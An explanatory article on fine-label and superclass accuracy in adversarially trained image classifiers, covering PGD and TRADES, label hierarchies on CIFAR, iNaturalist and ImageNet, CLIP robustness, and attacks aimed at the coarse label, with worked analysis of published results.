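# Coarse-label and fine-label accuracy in adversarially trained classifiers

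## What are coarse and fine accuracy, and what is adversarial training?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. These classes often fall into natural groups. For example, oak, maple and pine are all trees. Fine accuracy is the share of pictures for which the classifier gets the specific class right, and coarse accuracy is the share for which it gets the group right. If it labels a photograph of an oak "maple", the answer counts as correct for coarse accuracy but not for fine accuracy.

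The distinction is useful in studying adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on such pictures. Networks trained this way still make many mistakes under attack, but in some of them the wrong label belongs to the same coarse group as the right one. The number of these mistakes depends on the label set, the attack and the training.

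### Label hierarchies

A label hierarchy is a tree whose leaves are the fine labels, the most specific classes, and whose higher nodes are groups of fine labels. In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) require that every node has at least one descendant on each level below it, that no two nodes on the same level share a descendant, and that the nodes on a level together cover everything beneath them. With a single layer of groups, this means that each fine label belongs to exactly one coarse label, or superclass. Fine labels under the same superclass are called sibling classes.

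A coarse prediction needs no second classifier. The network gives each fine label a probability and predicts the most probable one, and a look-up table maps that label to its superclass. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) computes coarse accuracy this way, as the percentage of fine predictions that fall in the correct superclass. One could instead add up the probabilities within each superclass and pick the largest sum, and the paper uses such sums in one of its training losses. The two rules can disagree. Suppose four fine labels form two superclasses of two, and the network outputs 0.35 and 0.05 for the first pair and 0.30 and 0.30 for the second. The look-up rule picks the first superclass because 0.35 is the highest single probability, but the sum rule picks the second because its total is 0.60, compared with 0.40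 for the first.

Much of the evidence on coarse and fine accuracy comes from CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky lists its 100 classes in 20 superclasses of five. The superclass "trees", for example, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. The grouping follows meaning more than appearance, and in places it is arbitrary. Mushrooms are in "fruit and vegetables", though Krizhevsky concedes that they are not really either. Buses and trains are in "vehicles 1" but streetcars are in "vehicles 2", so mistaking a train for a streetcar is a coarse error, while mistaking a pine for a palm is not. A coarse score therefore depends partly on the judgment of whoever chose the groups. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) groups the same 100 classes differently, in a six-level tree.

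CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 6,000 pictures each, and Krizhevsky's page lists no superclasses for it. Ma and colleagues grouped its classes into animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship, truck).

Two other label sets have much deeper trees. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, derived iNaturalist-H from a collection of wildlife photographs. Its classes are 1,010 species, which form the leaves of an eight-level biological taxonomy. It has roughly 187,000 training pictures, but a few species have many and most have few. ImageNet usually has 1,000 classes, and its tree comes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by "is a" relations (a husky is a dog, a dog is a mammal). ImageNet's groups differ greatly in size. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, count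 130 classes of canines and 13 of felines.

In a deep tree, "right group" has no single meaning, since every level has its own groups. Bertinetto and colleagues therefore grade each mistake by the height of the lowest common ancestor, the lowest node above both the predicted label and the true one. Jeanneret and colleagues average this height over all misclassified pictures and call the result the average mistake. Because the average leaves out pictures that the network gets right, it can fall even when the network gets worse. For example, a network with 100 mistakes at height 4 has an average mistake of 4. If it makes another 100 mistakes at height 1, on pictures it used to get right, the average falls to 2.5.

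For years few people looked at such measures. The organisers of the ImageNet competition found that flat and hierarchical error rates ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 they reported only the flat rate. Bertinetto and colleagues argue that this left out useful information, because the number of mistakes that well-known networks made on ImageNet fell sharply over the years while the distribution of their severity changed very little.

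### Adversarial examples and how to find them

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) define an adversarial example as an input modified very slightly with the intent to cause a misclassification. Citing earlier work, they note that classifiers fail far more often on adversarial changes than on much larger random noise.

The perturbation budget ε defines "very slightly" as the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a norm. A CIFAR picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any one of these numbers, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Ma and colleagues use an L2 budget of 0.5, with values rescaled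 to run from 0 to 1. An attacker could use this budget to move every value by a little over 2 steps, or to move a single value by half its range. The two budgets permit different changes, so a robust accuracy means little without its norm and ε.

The usual way to search within the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its step as

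xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, θ is the network's weights, y is the true label, and L is the loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The attacker keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then brings the picture back within the budget if it has left it. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. "PGD-20" means 20 such steps. A single step with α = ε is an older attack called the fast gradient sign method.

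Fine robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share of pictures that a network labels correctly under every permitted change. Accuracy against any particular attack is only an upper estimate of it, because a better search might find harmful changes that the attack missed. Mądry and colleagues, for example, report that one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scores 87.3% on clean pictures, 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, with each attack limited to a budget of 8/255. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is some evidence that PGD's estimate is not far too high, but it only applies to searches that use gradients, and they do not claim to have ruled out rare, isolated points with higher loss.

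The attack above is untargeted. Its loss depends only on the probability of the true label, so when the probability of "oak" drops from 0.9 to 0.1 the loss rises by the same amount whether the remainder goes to "maple" or to "truck". Nothing in the formula steers the picture towards a sibling class or away from one. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label ŷ and lowers its loss instead:

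xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, ŷ)) ]

If ŷ lies outside the true superclass, success means a coarse error as well as a fine one.

The question of fine and coarse mistakes first came up in this choice of attack. Kurakin and colleagues observed that raising the loss of the true class is good enough for data sets with few and very distinct classes, such as CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they noted, it could produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They responded with a targeted attack that pushes the network toward the class to which it assigns the lowest probability for the clean picture. This yields mistakes like taking a dog for an airplane.

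Ozbulak and colleagues later quantified the dog-breed remark. They started from 19,025 ImageNet pictures that seven networks all classified correctly, built adversarial pictures against one network and recorded the answers of the others. Of the 53,294 successful adversarial pictures made from pictures of canines, 84.6% were classified as another canine. The number of dog breeds explains part of this, since a wrong class drawn at random would be a canine about 13% of the time. For felines the figure was 51.3%, but a random wrong class would be a feline only about 1% of the time, so the tendency to stay within the group is, if anything, stronger there. These networks had standard training (on unaltered pictures only), so mistakes under attack can cluster by group without any robust training. The PGD budget was large, at 38/255, and the attacker had no access to the network that gave the answer.

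### Adversarial training and TRADES

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over pictures x with labels y, and δ is the change to the picture. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, for every batch of pictures, the developer runs a few steps of PGD against the current network (seven in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues), then updates the weights on the perturbed pictures as if they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that such an update moves the weights in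 a direction that lowers the adversarial loss if the inner problem is solved exactly and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still falls steadily during training.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean pictures. A wide network reaches 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures after standard training, but only 87.3% after adversarial training. Network size also matters. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up giving the same answer for every picture.

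Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the price adjustable. They split the error under attack into two parts, the pictures that the network gets wrong even when clean and those that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

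The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture x, for which the network outputs the probabilities f(x). The second measures how far an attacker can move the output from f(x) by replacing x with a nearby picture x′, and it does not use the true label. Raising 1/λ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

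In both formulas y is the fine label, and neither formula includes the superclass. Nothing in either training method marks "maple" as a better mistake for an oak than "truck". Any tendency of the network to choose a sibling class when it errs must come from the images and the network itself.

### How the two accuracies are linked

Take any set of predictions and score it by the look-up rule. A prediction with the right fine label has the right superclass automatically, because each fine label belongs to only one. The remaining predictions have a wrong fine label, and some share q of them, the within-superclass error share, still fall in the right superclass. Adding the two groups gives

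coarse accuracy = fine accuracy + (1 − fine accuracy) × q

Since q cannot be negative, coarse accuracy can never be lower than fine accuracy on the same predictions, so only the size of the gap between them is informative. This ordering is not guaranteed if the coarse answer comes from summed probabilities or a separate network, or if the two accuracies come from different attacks. In the four-label example above, if the first label is correct, the fine prediction is right but the coarse prediction from summed probabilities is wrong.

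To see how the identity applies under attack, suppose a network gets 600 fine labels right out of 1,000 clean pictures, and 160 of the 400 mistakes stay in the right superclass. Then q is 0.4 and coarse accuracy is 76%. An attack cuts the correct fine labels to 200. If q remains at 0.4, 320 of the 800 mistakes stay in the right superclass and coarse accuracy is 52%. Fine accuracy has fallen 40 points and coarse accuracy only 24, so the gap between them has doubled from 16 points to 32. The gap doubled because there are twice as many mistakes, each as likely to leave the superclass as before, so it doesn't show that the attack spares the superclass.

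For this reason q is often more informative than the gap, and readers can compute it from published coarse and fine accuracies by dividing the gap by the fine error rate. In a two-level tree, the average height of a mistake is 2 − q, because an error within the right superclass has height 1 and any other error has height 2. But q should be compared with the value that random errors would produce. In CIFAR-100, a wrong fine label drawn at random lands in the right superclass 4 times in 99, or about 4% of the time. In CIFAR-10, split into six animals and four vehicles, it does so about 47% of the time. A q of 0.5 would therefore be far above chance on CIFAR-100 but close to chance on CIFAR-10.

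## How large is the gap under ordinary attacks?

Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-50 image classifiers on CIFAR-100 in several ways and measured both accuracies. They attacked every test picture using untargeted PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The attack aimed only at the fine label. Under 20 steps of PGD, the adversarially trained network's fine accuracy fell from 58.6% to 21.4%, and its coarse accuracy fell from 69.8% to 37.8%.

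On CIFAR-100, coarse accuracy falls by 32 points under attack, nearly as much as the 37-point fall in fine accuracy. This contradicts the common summary that coarse accuracy stays high under attack. Out of every 100 clean pictures, the network labels about 59 correctly, gives 11 the wrong class within the right superclass, and puts 30 in the wrong superclass. Under attack these numbers become roughly 21, 16 and 62, so most of the added mistakes fall outside the correct superclass.

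The attack widens the gap between coarse-label and fine-label accuracy from 11 points to 16, but the network also makes nearly twice as many mistakes. The share of mistakes that stay within the correct superclass, q, falls from 27% on clean images to 21% under attack. If q had stayed at 27%, the gap would have grown to 21 points.

This fall may have happened because the new mistakes leave the superclass more often than the old ones did. If all the old mistakes kept their labels, only about 14% of the new ones landed in the right superclass. Alternatively, the attack may have made old mistakes worse. Ma and colleagues attacked every picture, including those the network already got wrong. On a picture that is already misclassified, PGD keeps lowering the probability of the true label, and this can move the prediction from a wrong class in the right superclass to one outside it. The published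 totals are not enough to separate the two effects.

Even at 21%, q is far above the chance level of about 4%, or the 5% (one superclass in twenty) that Ma and colleagues use. The network's mistakes land on a sibling class about five times as often as random mistakes would, but about four in five still fall outside the correct superclass.

Longer attacks barely change these numbers. With 200 steps instead of 20, fine accuracy is 20.9% and coarse accuracy 37.0%. This suggests that 20 steps are enough to find most of the adversarial examples a longer attack would find, at least when the attack follows the gradient of the fine-label loss.

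The other robust networks in the experiment show that the two accuracies can move separately. TRADES does better than plain adversarial training on both, with 26.7% fine and 41.5% coarse accuracy under attack, but its q is almost the same at 20%. Its coarse accuracy is higher because it makes fewer mistakes, not because its mistakes are milder. Ma and colleagues trained another network on attacks that always targeted a random class outside the true superclass. Under the untargeted attack, its fine accuracy is only 17.2%, but its coarse accuracy is 41.3% and its q is 29%, the same as on clean pictures. Its coarse accuracy is 3.5 points higher than the plain adversarially trained network's, although its fine accuracy is 4 points lower. The coarse advantage disappears when the attacker aims at the superclass.

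The pattern is milder for attacks limited by the L2 norm. Ma and colleagues trained a separate network against these, with the following results:

| L2 budget | Fine accuracy | Coarse accuracy | Gap | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 64.4% | 74.9% | 10 points | 29% |
| 0.25 | 50.0% | 64.1% | 14 points | 28% |
| 0.5 | 36.4% | 53.8% | 17 points | 27% |

Here q hardly changes, so the gap widens almost entirely because there are more mistakes. Coarse accuracy still falls 21 points, compared with 28 for fine accuracy.

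### Comparing standard and robust networks

Under the L-infinity attack, the fine accuracy of the network with standard training drops from 73.2% to 0.01%, and its coarse accuracy drops from 82.6% to 24.9%. Almost every fine-label prediction is now wrong, so q, the share of those mistakes that stay within the correct coarse class, is also about 25%, down from 35% on clean images.

The difference between this 25% and the adversarially trained network's 21% doesn't show that standard training leads to milder mistakes under attack, because the two shares describe different pictures. For the standard network, q covers nearly the whole test set, while for the adversarially trained network it leaves out the 21% of pictures that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Those pictures are probably unusual, perhaps because they show very typical examples of their class.

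Suppose a stronger attack also broke the surviving pictures and left all other predictions unchanged. The adversarially trained network's q would be roughly 16% if none of the newly broken pictures were assigned to the right superclass, and roughly 38% if all of them were. The standard network's 25% is well inside this range, so these figures do not show which network makes milder mistakes on the same pictures. Determining this would require comparing the two networks on pictures that both get wrong.

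The same caution applies to clean pictures, where q is 35% after standard training, 27% after adversarial training and 25% after TRADES. The robust networks make more mistakes, including some on pictures that the standard network gets right. Still, these figures give no evidence that robust training makes a network's mistakes on clean pictures more sensible.

### Inconsistencies in the CIFAR-100 figures

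The paper's CIFAR-100 results are less reliable because the figures for a budget of 4/255 are identical to those for 8/255, to the last digit, in all but one entry. That entry differs by a single digit, and in it the larger budget appears to do less damage than the smaller one. Halving the budget should leave a robust network with clearly higher accuracy, so one set must be a copy. The 8/255 figures are probably the genuine ones, since they agree closely with the results for 50, 100 and 200 steps at that budget. The 4/255 figures also conflict with another experiment in the paper, in which the adversarially trained network keeps 43.3% accuracy at 4/255 against a harder attack aimed at the superclass. An ordinary attack with the same budget should not have pushed coarse accuracy down to 37.8%.

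The second problem is that Ma and colleagues also report q directly, in a separate table, and their values under attack, 39.1% and 36.8%, don't fit the accuracies above. With a fine accuracy of 21.4%, either value would put the adversarially trained network's coarse accuracy at 50% or more, not 38%. In their discussion, they write that nearly 25% of the standard network's mistakes under attack remain in the correct coarse class, which is consistent with the lower values of q implied by the accuracies. The values of q used here therefore come from the accuracies. The dblp bibliography lists the paper as a 2021 preprint, with no journal or conference version that might resolve the discrepancy.

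### Where coarse accuracy does stay high

The result varies greatly with the label set. Ma and colleagues ran the same kind of attack, 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, on CIFAR-10, grouped into animals and vehicles, and on a 25-class subset of CIFAR-100, grouped into five superclasses (fish, vehicles, people, trees and insects). The accuracies in the table below are theirs, while q and its chance level follow from the label sets and the accuracy identity. Each cell gives the clean value and then the value under attack, in per cent.

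| Label set | Training | Fine accuracy | Coarse accuracy | q | Chance level of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 superclasses | Standard | 73.2 → 0.0 | 82.6 → 24.9 | 35 → 25 | 4 |
| | Adversarial | 58.6 → 21.4 | 69.8 → 37.8 | 27 → 21 | 4 |
| | TRADES | 57.1 → 26.7 | 67.7 → 41.5 | 25 → 20 | 4 |
| Subset, 5 superclasses | Standard | 72.8 → 0.0 | 92.7 → 65.5 | 73 → 66 | 17 |
| | Adversarial | 62.0 → 24.1 | 86.1 → 70.7 | 63 → 61 | 17 |
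| | TRADES | 59.3 → 28.4 | 84.2 → 69.6 | 61 → 58 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 superclasses | Standard | 92.9 → 0.0 | 98.9 → 79.7 | 85 → 80 | 47 |
| | Adversarial | 84.3 → 47.7 | 97.5 → 87.4 | 84 → 76 | 47 |
| | TRADES | 79.7 → 48.9 | 95.7 → 88.2 | 79 → 77 | 47 |

On CIFAR-10 the common summary is roughly right. Under attack, the adversarially trained network loses 37 points of fine accuracy but only 10 of coarse accuracy, and it still tells animals from vehicles in 87% of pictures. But much of this follows from having only two groups. If its mistakes had been spread at random over the wrong classes, coarse accuracy would still have been about 72%. The attack also harms the coarse distinction, raising the share of pictures put in the wrong group from 2.5% to 12.6%.

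The five-superclass subset is the most useful comparison for full CIFAR-100, because the images come from the same collection and the network has the same design. The adversarially trained network loses about the same fine accuracy on both, 38 points on the subset and 37 on the full set, but it loses only 15 points of coarse accuracy on the subset, compared with 32 on the full set. The subset has fewer superclasses for a mistaken label to land in, and its five are quite different from one another. Full CIFAR-100 has several superclasses of mammals and two of vehicles, so a plausible mistake can easily land in the wrong superclass.

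Which of the three label sets has the most tightly grouped mistakes depends on how we correct for chance. As a multiple of its chance level, q is highest on CIFAR-100 (about 5 times) and lowest on CIFAR-10 (1.6 times). But the adversarially trained network covers only 18% of the distance from chance to 100% on CIFAR-100, compared with a little over half on both the subset and CIFAR-10. It is therefore safer to report q and its chance level together than to combine them in one score.

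The standard networks in the table show that high coarse accuracy does not imply robustness. On CIFAR-10, the network with standard training gets no fine labels right under attack but still scores 79.7% on coarse labels. The attacker only needed to change the fine label, and usually did so without changing the prediction from an animal to a vehicle or the reverse. When the attacker tries to change the coarse label, coarse accuracy falls to zero.

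Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) found the same grouping of mistakes in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*. They trained robust networks on six data sets and recorded how often PGD pushed pictures from each class into each of the others. On CIFAR-10, the networks often confused cats and dogs with each other. On STL-10, which also has ten animal and vehicle classes, the networks almost never mistook dogs for trucks. Tian and colleagues conclude that few mistakes happen between classes from different superclasses.

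This fits the q of 76% in the table for CIFAR-10. It is also consistent with the CIFAR-100 result, where about 79% of the mistakes under attack leave the superclass, because far more classes lie outside the superclass than inside it. The 21% of mistakes that stay inside are spread over four siblings, or about 5% each, while the 79% that leave are spread over 95 classes, or less than 1% each. On average, a sibling is therefore about six times as likely to be the wrong prediction as a class outside the superclass, so a chart of confusions between pairs of classes will show bright spots among siblings.

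Under PGD, Tian and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies between 63% and 72% of the pictures in each of the four vehicle classes, but only 25% (cats) to 60% (horses) in the animal classes, so it makes most of its mistakes on animals. A wrong label drawn at random for an animal is another animal five times out of nine, while for a vehicle it is another vehicle only three times out of nine. Weighting by where the mistakes occur therefore raises the chance level of q from 47% to about 49%, which is too small a change to explain a q of 76%.

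### Severity in a deeper tree

iNaturalist-H has a deeper tree, so mistakes can be graded more finely. A mistake has height 1 if the true and predicted species share a genus, 2 if they share only a family, 3 for an order, 4 for a biological class such as birds, and so on up to 7 if they share only the root.

Jeanneret and colleagues trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, on this data set with a form of adversarial training that takes less compute because it uses each gradient calculation to update both the weights and the perturbation. Perturbations in training were limited to 4/255. They label this network "standard" in their tables only because it lacks the hierarchical curriculum they propose. Fifty steps of PGD cut its accuracy from 29.6% to 11.1%, while the average mistake severity stayed at 3.25. Severity was also 3.25 after 5 steps and after 100, with accuracy at 13.9% and 11.1% respectively.

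An average height of 3.25 means that a typical wrong answer is slightly further from the correct species than another species of the same order would be. Given the group sizes at each level, a wrong species drawn at random would have an average height of about 5.5. The network's mistakes are much closer than random ones, with or without an attack.

The constant average includes both mistakes the network made before the attack and mistakes the attack caused. Jeanneret and colleagues attacked only the pictures that the network had classified correctly, then averaged over all mistakes. About 70 in every 100 pictures were misclassified from the start and only 19 more were misclassified under attack, so the average would change little if the new mistakes were somewhat more severe. But for it to stay at 3.25 to two decimal places, the new mistakes must have an average height between about 3.2 and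 3.3. The mistakes that PGD causes in this network are therefore about as severe as the ones the network makes without an attack.

On CIFAR-100, by contrast, mistakes became more distant under attack. This may be partly because the procedures differed. The iNaturalist-H attack skipped pictures the network already misclassified, so those mistakes could not get worse, whereas Ma and colleagues attacked such pictures too. The networks, pictures and attack budgets also differed, so comparing the two experiments cannot show which difference was responsible.

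Networks trained with larger budgets behave in much the same way. The table below shows results for each network under PGD with the budget it was trained for. The first three networks use the less compute-intensive form of adversarial training, with settings that Jeanneret and colleagues chose separately for each budget, and the last three use TRADES.

| Training | Budget | Accuracy, clean → attacked | Average mistake, clean → attacked |
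|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 4/255 | 31.4% → 12.3% | 3.21 → 3.20 |
| Adversarial | 6/255 | 24.9% → 7.1% | 3.44 → 3.44 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 19.7% → 4.3% | 3.76 → 3.71 |
| TRADES | 4/255 | 23.9% → 11.1% | 3.33 → 3.34 |
| TRADES | 6/255 | 21.3% → 7.0% | 3.49 → 3.50 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 19.9% → 4.0% | 3.59 → 3.61 |

The attack never changes the average height of the mistakes by more than 0.05. The average falls slightly for the adversarially trained network at 8/255. By the same calculation as before, the new mistakes there have an average height of about 3.4 or 3.5, which makes them milder than the mistakes on clean pictures, whose average is 3.76.

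The perturbation budget used in training affects the severity of mistakes more than the attack does. As the budget rises from 4/255 to 8/255, the average severity on clean images, measured as distance from the true label, rises from 3.21 to 3.76 with adversarial training and from 3.33 to 3.59 with TRADES. Networks trained to resist larger perturbations also make more mistakes on clean images.

### Recent vision-language networks

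The experiments above all date from 2021 and use networks trained on a fixed list of labels. Much recent work on robustness starts from CLIP, a network trained on pairs of pictures and texts. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "This is a photo of a wolf", and picks the closest match. It can therefore classify pictures from data sets whose labels it was never trained on, a method called zero-shot classification.

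Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, measured both fine and coarse accuracy for an adversarially trained network. Their baseline is TeCoA, an earlier method that fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on adversarial ImageNet images. They attacked it with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that is usually harder to resist than PGD alone, at a budget of 1/255. Fine-label accuracy, averaged over 15 data sets, fell from 52.6% to 37.6%. Superclass accuracy fell from 61.8% to 55.3% on the same attacked images.

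The vision-language network lost 6.5 points of coarse accuracy and 15 points of fine accuracy, a ratio of 0.44. For Ma and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the ratio is 0.86 on full CIFAR-100 and 0.41 on the five-superclass subset. The vision-language network's ratio is closer to the subset figure, but there are several reasons not to give this similarity much weight.

Most importantly, the superclass answer comes from a separate set of texts that name the superclasses, not from the look-up rule, so the accuracy identity does not apply and q cannot be calculated from these figures. The attacker also never saw the superclass texts when altering the pictures, which may have reduced the effect on coarse accuracy.

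The coarse labels are also inconsistent across data sets. Dong and colleagues took superclasses from WordNet for ImageNet, but for data sets without a ready-made class hierarchy they asked ChatGPT to propose groups and checked them by hand. An average over such different groupings has no single chance level. Finally, the attack budget is an eighth of the one used on CIFAR-100.

A budget as small as 1/255 is typical of this line of work because fine-label accuracy is already low at that level. Under AutoAttack at this budget, the original CLIP averages 2.7% over the 15 data sets and classifies no ImageNet images correctly. TeCoA reaches 39.1% on ImageNet and 32.6% on CIFAR-100. The best version of Dong and colleagues' method reaches 46.2% on ImageNet and 40.6% on CIFAR-100, with an average of 43.9%.

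Accuracy drops quickly as the budget grows. Without the extra label trees used in the best version, the method averages 44.3% under 20 steps of PGD at 1/255, 27.2% at 2/255 and 9.9% at 4/255. Training for the larger budget helps only partly. A version trained at 4/255 averages 14.7% under AutoAttack at that budget, and its accuracy on clean images is 38.8%, compared with 62.1% for the version trained at 1/255.

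## Does coarse accuracy survive an attack aimed at the coarse label?

In the measurements so far, the attacker wanted a wrong fine label and did not care whether an oak became a maple or a truck. An attacker who specifically wants the truck would search differently. What the superclass can withstand is its coarse robust accuracy, the share of pictures whose superclass stays right under every permitted change. For any network and any budget, this number lies between two others:

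fine robust accuracy ≤ coarse robust accuracy ≤ coarse accuracy under a fine-label attack

Coarse robust accuracy is at least as high as fine robust accuracy, and no higher than coarse accuracy under the fine-label attack. This holds if the pictures, norm and budget are the same throughout and the superclass is looked up from the predicted fine label. Suppose the network predicts "oak" for a picture of an oak under every permitted change. The look-up table maps "oak" to "trees", so the coarse prediction is also correct under every change, and the picture counts towards coarse robust accuracy as well as fine. If the network predicts some tree under every permitted change, but not always "oak", the picture still counts towards coarse robust accuracy. It also counts towards coarse accuracy under the fine-label attack, because the change that attack finds is one of the permitted changes.

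Of the three measures, only coarse accuracy under a coarse-label attack shows how robust the superclass is. Fine robust accuracy counts a change from oak to maple as an error, even though the superclass is still correct. Coarse accuracy under a fine-label attack depends on which class the prediction ends up in when the attack isn't trying to move it out of the superclass.

Published robust accuracies come from particular attacks, so they are only upper estimates. Any change that produces a wrong superclass also produces a wrong fine label, so true fine robust accuracy cannot exceed true coarse robust accuracy. If the published figures violate this order, one of the attacks was too weak. Ma and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a loss that penalised superclass errors in addition to fine ones. Under untargeted PGD, it had 38.3% fine accuracy and 87.4% coarse accuracy. A coarse-label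 attack then cut its coarse accuracy to 22.3%. Its fine robust accuracy is therefore at most 22.3%, so the 38.3% figure is at least 16 points too high.

### How to attack a superclass

The most direct way to attack the coarse label is to target every fine label outside the true superclass. Ma and colleagues try these labels one at a time, running targeted PGD from a random starting point for each. They stop if the network ends up predicting the target label, so an image survives only if every target fails. On CIFAR-100 there are 95 targets, so with 20 steps each, a surviving image takes 1,900 steps, compared with 20 for the ordinary attack. Because this requires so much computation, they attacked only 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 test images.

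Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022), in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, looked for methods that need less computation. Their simplest change is to rank the outside labels by logit, the raw score that the network gives each class before it converts scores to probabilities, and try the highest first. If the network gives a picture of an oak a higher logit for "broccoli" than for "truck", the picture is easier to push to "broccoli". Sorting doesn't change which pictures the attack succeeds on if the attacker tries every target, but successful attacks finish sooner. It also lets the attacker stop after the first few targets without weakening the attack much.

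They also tried dropping targets altogether and running a single untargeted attack with a loss that covers the whole superclass. The choice of loss turns out to matter a great deal. Let S be the set of fine labels in the true superclass and pᵢ the probability of label i. An obvious candidate is to add up the ordinary cross-entropy losses of all the labels in S and raise the total:

L = − Σ ln pᵢ, summed over i in S

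This attack fails almost completely. On CIFAR-100, a robust network still predicts the correct superclass for 72.1% of images under the attack, compared with 76.5% without it. Even a network with standard training gets 77.2% right, although other coarse-label attacks reduce its accuracy to zero. Kumano and colleagues explain that the attack's terms conflict, because lowering the probability of one class raises those of the others, including its siblings.

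For a label j inside a superclass of five, the derivative of L with respect to its logit is 5pⱼ − 1. If the network gives "oak" a probability of 0.9, this derivative is +3.5, so raising the loss raises the logit of "oak". The four siblings have probabilities near zero and derivatives near −1, so their logits fall. The loss can grow without limit while the network becomes more confident in the right answer, because the siblings' terms go to infinity as their probabilities approach zero.

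Adding the probabilities before taking the logarithm avoids the problem:

L = − ln Σ pᵢ, summed over i in S

With this loss, the derivative is negative for every label inside the superclass and positive for every label outside it, so nothing in the loss pushes the prediction back towards a tree. The attack cuts the robust network's coarse accuracy to 27.1%. It is weaker when the network is almost certain of the superclass, because all the derivatives are close to zero. That is probably why it fails on 6.6% of pictures on the standard network.

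The attacker can also compare logits directly, by raising the highest logit outside the superclass minus the highest logit inside it. This difference is positive exactly when the look-up rule gives the wrong superclass. But raising it pushes down only one inside label at a time, and Kumano and colleagues suggest that the search can oscillate, with "maple" rising as "oak" falls and then the reverse. The best of their single-run losses replaces the highest inside logit with the sum of all the inside logits, each multiplied by its probability, and also multiplies the highest outside logit by its probability.

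Jeanneret and colleagues built a similar attack for deep trees. The attacker picks a level, such as the biological order, and treats each node on that level as a class. The probability of a node is the sum of the probabilities of the species below it. This is equivalent to giving the node a logit equal to log Σ exp(ℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the logit of species i and the sum runs over the species below the node. The largest term usually dominates, so to save computation they replace the sum with a maximum:

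L = − log [ exp(m_y) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ) ]

Here mⱼ is the highest logit among the species under node j, and y is the node that contains the true species. The node with the highest m always contains the predicted species, so this loss also agrees with the look-up rule.

### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The coarse accuracy of Ma and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network falls from 37.8% under the fine-label attack to 24.6% under the search over all outside targets, which aims at the superclass with the same budget of 8/255 and the same 20 steps. Fine accuracy under the fine-label attack is 21.4%, so the gap between coarse and fine accuracy shrinks from 16 points to about 3 when each is measured under the attack aimed at it. Compared with clean pictures, the network loses 45 points of coarse accuracy under the search, more than the 37 points of fine accuracy it loses under the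 fine-label attack. The coarse accuracy of the network with standard training falls from 24.9% under the fine-label attack to 0% under the search.

TRADES does better but shows the same pattern. Its coarse accuracy falls from 41.5% to 30.0%, while its fine accuracy is 26.7%. The network trained on attacks that targeted random classes outside the superclass falls further, from 41.3% to 22.1%. It loses its lead over plain adversarial training and ends up 2.5 points behind, though a deficit of that size could be due to chance on 1,000 pictures.

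Kumano and colleagues provide an independent check, with wider networks on CIFAR-100 and on 5,000 ImageNet images. They also limited perturbations to 8/255, and used 100 steps per run. The table gives the coarse accuracy of their adversarially trained networks and the time each attack took on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 64.2% | – |
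| Fine-label attack | 43.1% | 26.1% | 2 min |
| Summed cross-entropy | 72.1% | 37.2% | 3 min |
| Logarithm of summed probability | 27.1% | 23.7% | 1 min |
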